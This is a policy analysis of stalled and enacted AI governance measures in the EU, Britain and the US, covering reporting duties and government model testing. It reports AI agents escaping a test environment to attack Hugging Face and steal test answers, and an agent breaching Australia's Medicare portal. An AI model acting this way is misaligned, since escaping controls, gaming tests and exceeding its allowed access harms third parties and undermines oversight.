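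The Commission, which had proposed the AI Liability Directive, was still pursuing it in July 2024, when it sent out an updated text, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January 2025, was also interested in continuing, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But opinion inside the Commission changed. *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had pushed strongly for withdrawal, and that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully invested in defending it.

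Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback* reports that Virkkunen denied American pressure had played a part and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. In April she gave a parliamentary committee two further reasons, according to Kroet's (2025) *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. The first was that each country would implement a directive in its own way, so the rules would not be uniform. A directly binding regulation would have addressed this. The second was that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones, an objection that no redesign of the directive could have addressed.

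The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025) gives "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason for withdrawing the liability directive. This was probably true, but it does not fully explain the decision. The Commission gave the same reason for planning to withdraw a proposal on equal treatment that dated from 2008 and was still blocked. The final list of withdrawals, which the Commission approved in July 2025, includes the liability directive but not the equal treatment proposal (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). Deadlock evidently did not force the Commission to withdraw a proposal it wanted to keep.

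No one with comparable authority took over the directive, although the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, already did part of what that directive was meant to do. The revised law covers software. Frattone notes that it applies to injury, damaged property and lost data, but not to purely financial losses or violations of personality rights. Those claims remain under 27 different national systems, and Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that this makes things harder for European companies as well.

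The innovation framing therefore probably explains why the Commission gave up on the proposal in February 2025 instead of leaving it pending. It is a much weaker explanation for why Europe has no such law, because most member states already had doubts nine months earlier.

### Britain's frontier AI bill

In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to "place requirements on" developers of the most powerful AI models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). Two years later it had still not introduced a bill to do so. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills on cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition, but no separate bill on AI (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

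The summer's incidents with AI agents renewed attention to the subject. On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported on them to Parliament and said that control over these systems had to advance along with their abilities (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the government announced changes to existing legislation and a new system for responding to incidents in October. It presented the package as national defence in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). A few days earlier, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

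On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing. The committee wants the government to legislate, but it can only make recommendations.

The British government had a large majority in the House of Commons and could have passed the bill it promised, whereas the Commission needs the agreement of member states and the European Parliament. The delay therefore suggests that ministers lacked either the will or a settled idea of what they wanted. But the bill does not count as stranded, because there was never a detailed proposal. The government has not said that it has dropped the idea, and it may never say so, since a government can abandon a promise by not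 acting on it. "Delayed" is the fairest description for late 2026, though "replaced by something smaller" might be better if the October measures lead only to a narrow law on security.

### The AI Elections Accord

Leading AI companies signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference in 2024. They promised to improve tools for detecting AI-generated content, to assess their models for risks to elections and to tell the public what they were doing. Kraus notes that many of them published progress updates, but that the accord expired at the end of 2024 and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. He counts this as part of the wider retreat from safety.

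That is plausible as a comment on the mood in Munich, but the accord was not stranded. The companies wrote it for the 2024 elections, and it ended on schedule. The conference gave them a place to announce it but had no authority over them, so the accord had no sponsor that could drop it. A detailed plan for a second accord would count as stranded if a government had backed it and then abandoned it, but Kraus mentions no such plan.

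### What would have happened otherwise

A proposal counts as stranded if it would have got further without the change of framing. Nobody can observe this directly, but some kinds of evidence can make it more or less likely. Much of that evidence is missing for these four cases.

Drafts show whether officials were still working on a proposal. If they revised the text until the political change and then stopped, the change is a plausible cause. The liability directive fits this pattern only on the Commission's side, and in Britain there is no published draft to follow. Budgets are better evidence for institutions than for laws, which cost little before they pass. For example, the British government gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and later funding can show whether the government's commitment continued after the name changed.

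Votes are stronger evidence, since politicians have to commit themselves. California's legislature voted for SB 1047, which is one reason its history is much clearer. Neither the Council nor the full European Parliament ever voted on the liability directive. The Parliament's internal market committee called for its rejection on 24 February 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal. Members did not expect a vote of the full Parliament before early 2026, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. By withdrawing the proposal, the Commission prevented the vote that would have shown whether it could pass.

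Officials' stated reasons are hard to trust. The Commission had an obvious interest in denying that it had yielded to Washington. In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, Axel Voss, the German member who was steering the directive through Parliament, blamed industry lobbyists, but he had an interest in blaming something other than the text. Reasons given before the shift, such as France's objections of October 2024, deserve more weight.

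Comparing a stalled proposal with a similar one can also help show why it stalled. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* compares that directive with the revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed at the same time. The Product Liability Directive became law in October 2024 while the AI Liability Directive was stuck. Both faced the same governments and political climate, so the AI Liability Directive must have had problems of its own.

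American measures pose a different difficulty. The change of framing arrived with a new president who was already a critic of Biden's AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Commerce's reporting rule had a published draft and an active sponsor until then, so it would probably have advanced under a president who wanted it. It is much harder to say whether it would have survived under a Trump administration more worried about AI, because Trump might have revoked Biden's order anyway.

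## Reporting duties for frontier developers

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to tell the US government about the largest AI training runs before they began, but it never finished the rule. California and New York have since passed laws that require companies to report different things to different offices. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how little California's law covers.

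### What Commerce proposed

The reporting duty in EO 14110 covered companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models, and anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the details in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024.

The draft applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. But the bureau estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them well-funded technology companies. It also thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

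A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered the duty. So would acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, if its machines were networked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold.

A company would have emailed the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing every such activity it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that had filed once and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

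A company that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have to report it by 15 April, because the run would start within six months of that deadline. If the bureau sent its questions immediately, it would have the answers by mid-May, more than two months before training began. The company would report safety test results in a later quarter, once there was a model to test.

The questions had to cover four topics:

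- training activities, under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected those;
- the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) and what the company had done about them;
- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

The bureau wanted red-teaming results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Adding safeguards did not exempt developers, because the definition of a dual-use model covered models with or without them. Owners of clusters had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

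The bureau could not have stopped or delayed a training run under this rule. The draft also contained no specific duty to report accidents, which later became central to the state laws.

### Which models would have counted

The number of operations needed to train a typical language model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four happen when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. The proposed rule also counted one multiplication and one addition as two operations.

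A model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 20 trillion training tokens (2×10¹³) therefore needs about 1.2×10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer would have had to notify Commerce. With half as many tokens, training needs 6×10²⁵ operations, and the developer would not have had to report it. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Training compute depends on a model's design as well as its size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that used a tenth of them for each token would need about 1.2×10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, far below the threshold.

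Later training complicates the count. A developer might stop at 6×10²⁵ operations, then spend another 5×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. That would bring the total to 1.1×10²⁶. The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but did not make clear whether a company should add separate runs together. The California and New York laws count the original training and all later modifications towards the total.

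### Objections to the rule

Many people consider the computation used to train a model a poor proxy for its danger. Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, applies equally to Commerce's rule, which had the same threshold. The threshold could also cover a very large model that turns out to be fairly harmless.

The rule's defenders replied that Commerce could revise the thresholds, and that the bureau had asked for public comments on them. They added that developers know in advance roughly how much computation they will use, that advance notice was much of the rule's purpose, and that the threshold only determined whom the bureau would question. The bureau expected the survey to take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

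So questioning the developer of a harmless model would have been a small burden. Missing a dangerous small model could have been much worse, and apart from the lower biological threshold, these replies do not address that risk. Even so, the objection is weaker against a questionnaire than against a law that bans or licenses models.

The other main objection was that the rule stretched its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which it defines broadly enough to include homeland security. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the rule as a continuation of the bureau's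 long history of surveying defence suppliers. The bureau had already used the same power for its mandatory survey of AI companies in January 2024.

The objection from Republicans in Congress seems weak for computing clusters, because their number and location are ordinary questions about industrial capacity. It is stronger for tests of whether a model can copy itself. The bureau argued that it needed the results to decide whether the government should invest in countermeasures or better safeguards. That connection to defence is real but loose, and similar reasoning would let Commerce question almost any industry with dangerous products. The act also refers to studies, and it is debatable whether a quarterly reporting system with no end date is a study.

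### After EO 14110

Trump froze new regulations before Commerce had finished the rule, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report. It is less clear whether the department also formally withdrew the proposal. AGORA's copy of the Federal Register text lists the rule as proposed and not finalised, but the copy dates from November 2024. A formal withdrawal would make little practical difference, since a proposed rule binds nobody and Commerce was no longer instructed to finish this one.

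The Commerce Department may still have the power to demand information from AI companies. The draft cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, EO 14110, and a 2012 order that gave Commerce the president's powers under the act. Trump's revocation of EO 14110 did not change the other two. A future commerce secretary could probably send AI companies another mandatory survey if the relevant part of the act were in force. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it. A permanent duty to report every quarter would be legally riskier, because no court has ruled on whether the act allows one.

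The Trump administration preferred voluntary cooperation. In the incident response section of its July 2025 action plan, it asked agencies to add AI to the government's existing procedures for dealing with cyberattacks and to encourage companies to share information about vulnerabilities. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. None of these measures requires developers to tell the government anything, and early access to models under EO 14409 is also voluntary.

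### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the thinking behind it. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. The aim is to give legislators better information for later laws.

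California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months, they must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

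Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
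- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Every kind of incident on the list except the last requires that someone has already been harmed.

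New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws as identical in scope, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

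The amending bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), is stricter than California's law in several respects. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement with the office, including details of their main owners, and share its running costs. The office may add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could lower the threshold for reporting incidents without a new statute.

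| | Commerce's 2024 proposal | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | 2025 action plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never finished | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Policy without legal duties |
| Recipient | Bureau of Industry and Security | Cal OES, and the public for frameworks and release reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public for frameworks and release reports | Federal agencies and other companies |
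| Trigger | Large training run or cluster, including planned ones | New model, internal risk assessment or critical safety incident | Same as California | Cyber incident or vulnerability |
| Content | Training plans, security of weights, test results, clusters | Safety framework, risk summaries, short description of incidents | Same, plus ownership | Whatever companies choose to share |
| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None |
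| Secrecy | Confidential under the Defense Production Act | Incident and internal-use reports exempt from public records law, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Same, with summaries from 2028 | Depends on the arrangement |
| Penalty | The act's general penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers | None |

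The two states' rules give the public more information than the Commerce Department's proposal would have, because Commerce planned to keep everything confidential. But neither state asks for advance notice of training runs or the location of computing clusters, so a federal official who wants to know what a company plans to train next year still depends on the company to share it voluntarily. No one else has sponsored those parts of Commerce's plan, and they are nearly abandoned.

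Congress could override both state laws, and their penalties are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

### The first year of SB 53

Nobody outside the state government can easily tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due before January 2027. Most of what the public knows comes from a watchdog group, a hack and a lawsuit.

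The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported the first complaint in February. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cybersecurity risk, apparently without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for on such models. In September the group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

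Both complaints rely on the section of SB 53 that makes a company's own framework binding. This approach suits a field that changes quickly, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so the Midas Project cannot enforce the law itself.

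The hack was more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they broke out of the test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that some 700 AI agents took part. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

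OpenAI had no duty to report any of this under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). The state's reading seems right because, although the attack was unsupervised and the models had evaded control, there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

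This is an awkward result for a law meant to collect evidence. Aviation regulators learn about dangers from near misses before a crash happens, but SB 53 makes reporting near misses almost entirely optional. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will have to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Wiener thinks it was a mistake to replace SB 1047 with a narrower law. The earlier bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, so the Hugging Face attack might have qualified. The attack was also reportable under the EU's AI Act, as Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

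Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Vance's warning about market leaders who ask for regulation is relevant, but a lower threshold for reporting incidents would burden OpenAI and a few rivals far more than any start-up.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued the company in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance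 (Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but accusations like these can also rest on older, more general law, so the state can take OpenAI to court over an incident the company did not have to report.

### Would any of these duties have revealed the Medicare breach sooner?

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is a useful test because its dates are known in unusual detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

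OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government health body and turned to Medicare's statistics service. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

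OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

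Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

The Commerce Department's rule would probably not have helped. If it had been in force, and OpenAI had sent its quarterly notice on 15 July and received questions the same day, its answers would have been due on 14 August, at least two days after its security team recorded the breach. OpenAI might have mentioned the incident under "other information" about safety if the bureau's questions had been broad enough and the security team had told the right people in time. Otherwise, its next answers would have been due in November.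 Either way, the information would have gone to the department, which could not normally have disclosed it.

SB 53 was in force but did not cover the breach, for the same reasons it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. If California had set a lower threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 15 days, by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. SB 53 lets that office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

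New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed by 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email. But the RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition of an incident would also have excluded the breach. Its rules on sharing reports are looser, and let the office send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase might include a foreign government, but nothing would have required the office to tell Australia. The action plan's provisions on sharing information are voluntary, and OpenAI also sent its email voluntarily.

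None of these measures requires developers to tell the victim, which is the most obvious duty in such a case. If developers had 72 hours to notify any organisation their AI system had broken into, Australia would have found out at least 26 days sooner. Such a rule would not need a threshold for deaths or damage, or a regulator to decide whether to pass the news on.

Even that rule might not have shortened most of the delay, because as many as 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done. Every deadline in the state laws starts when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents' activity as it happens. SB 53 and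 the RAISE Act come closest by requiring large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risks of internal use, but each company decides how closely to monitor.

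## Government testing of frontier models

Government testing fared better in 2025 than the reporting rule did. The British and American institutes changed their names and dropped some of their tasks, but companies kept giving them access to new models. US AISI had started with agreements with two developers, and by May 2026 its successor, CAISI, had agreements with five. A month later, Trump assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, to decide which models the government most wants to see. Since then, the public has learned much less about American testing.

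### The agreements of 2024

AISI's founders wanted to keep Britain from being surprised by progress in AI. US AISI also had a broad remit. Under Elizabeth Kelly, a former technology adviser to Biden, it worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and industry, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without penalty.

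They also left out every other frontier developer and did not provide for publishing any results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institutes published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, but nobody had committed to publishing a report on the next model.

Security was already part of US AISI's work under Biden. The institute set up a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA. The NSA was therefore involved in government AI testing well before Trump gave it the leading role.

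### What Britain's new name changed

Ten days after announcing AISI's new name, Peter Kyle explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and pointed to other programmes in his department that dealt with bias.

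Kyle also gave the institute more to do. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and one of its first subjects would be AI-generated images of child abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". That includes Chinese models and models with publicly downloadable weights, which testers can examine without the developer's permission.

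In the letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The government had left this out of its 14 February press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, so MPs got a somewhat broader description of the institute's job than the public did. In the release, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly right, because its 2023 founding paper also listed biased outputs among the things to test.

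The institute's later work was mostly consistent with Kyle's promise that it would not change. In July 2026, the institute was still examining how models behave on their own, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of its tests that month. It also still needed companies' consent to access models before release.

In the same press release, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services and scientific research. Britain was therefore asking for the company's help with economic growth while testing its models for danger. There is no sign that this made any test less strict, but an institute without legal powers is in a weak position if its own government is courting the company it examines.

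### From US AISI to CAISI

The American announcement was more combative. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint was odd because the centre replacing the institute would itself work mainly on national security.

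CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" gives priority to dangers that testers can already measure over more speculative ones, such as loss of control. NIST still houses the centre and also renamed the centre's consortium of outside organisations.

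The current task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the one from 2025. The centre is supposed to:

- be the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research;
- help write security guidelines and voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security;
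- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign ones;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The centre's evaluations of dangerous abilities continue US AISI's 2024 work but cover a narrower range of dangers. Opposing foreign regulation has little to do with testing, and it could make foreign governments wonder whether the centre's technical advice is neutral.

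The White House's action plan of July 2025 confirmed that CAISI would continue testing. It instructed the centre to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to look for weaknesses in adversaries' AI. It also called for research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, including for CAISI.

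Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

On testing, events over the next year favour MacKenzie. MeriTalk reports that CAISI kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026 the TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, and CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total is hard to reconcile with the idea that Lutnick had effectively closed the programme, although it does not show how many of the models were American or how thorough the tests were.

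On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, filling much of the gap that US AISI had left. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes the tests more informative, because a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack shows only that its safeguards worked on that occasion, not what someone could do with the model after getting past them.

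Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents these agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. That may be right about the White House, but the change was more gradual for CAISI, which had been testing models throughout.

Carvao's reading better fits the work CAISI has published. In September 2025 the centre reported on the "shortcomings and risks" of DeepSeek's models, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such reports can protect users, and they also promote American products.

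### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 started an argument over who should test frontier models. At the end of that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, met technology companies to discuss the model. The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of any AI that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to evaluate models, and that the White House seemed to prefer the spy agencies.

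Trump had a draft order ready that month with a 90-day window. He withdrew it on 21 May, according to the opinion site American Courant. On 2 June he signed EO 14409, which had a 30-day window instead.

The main provisions are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). They work as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can hack.
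2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA.
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
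5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027. The government's access could begin on 30 January. Trump set no minimum period between the partners' access and the public release, so the release could come a week later or months later. He also did not say what should happen if the tests reveal something alarming.

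Nothing in section 3 of Trump's order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Biden's definition of a dual-use model also included help with biological weapons and evading human control.

Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. The order also instructs agencies to protect government systems, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the Treasury, and prosecute people who hack with AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that all this relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

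A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

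The ban was either incomplete or temporary. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. Publishing the weaknesses of a rival's model fits the administration's aims better than publishing what an American model can do.

### Voluntary testing and compulsory controls

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two newest models. The controls forced both models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

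On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said publicly that the government had asked for the limited launch and that OpenAI had planned an open one. According to Stratfor, the company said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long ...". On the same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July.

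Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary programme amounted to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and write rules for when a president may restrict a model. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The evidence for this is two cases within two weeks, one in which the government used its powers and one in which it made a request. The pressure did not come from EO 14409 itself in either case, because the framework for voluntary access did not exist yet and the controls on Anthropic rested on export law. But a developer that saw Anthropic lose access to its customers would find it hard to refuse the government's next request, regardless of section 3. The administration later lifted the restrictions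 on Anthropic, so it is uncertain whether the events of June were the start of a system or an improvised response to two models that were unusually good at hacking.

### The unpublished framework

EO 14409 gave the agencies until 1 August to set up the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the final version with companies, including Nvidia, at a staff-level meeting.

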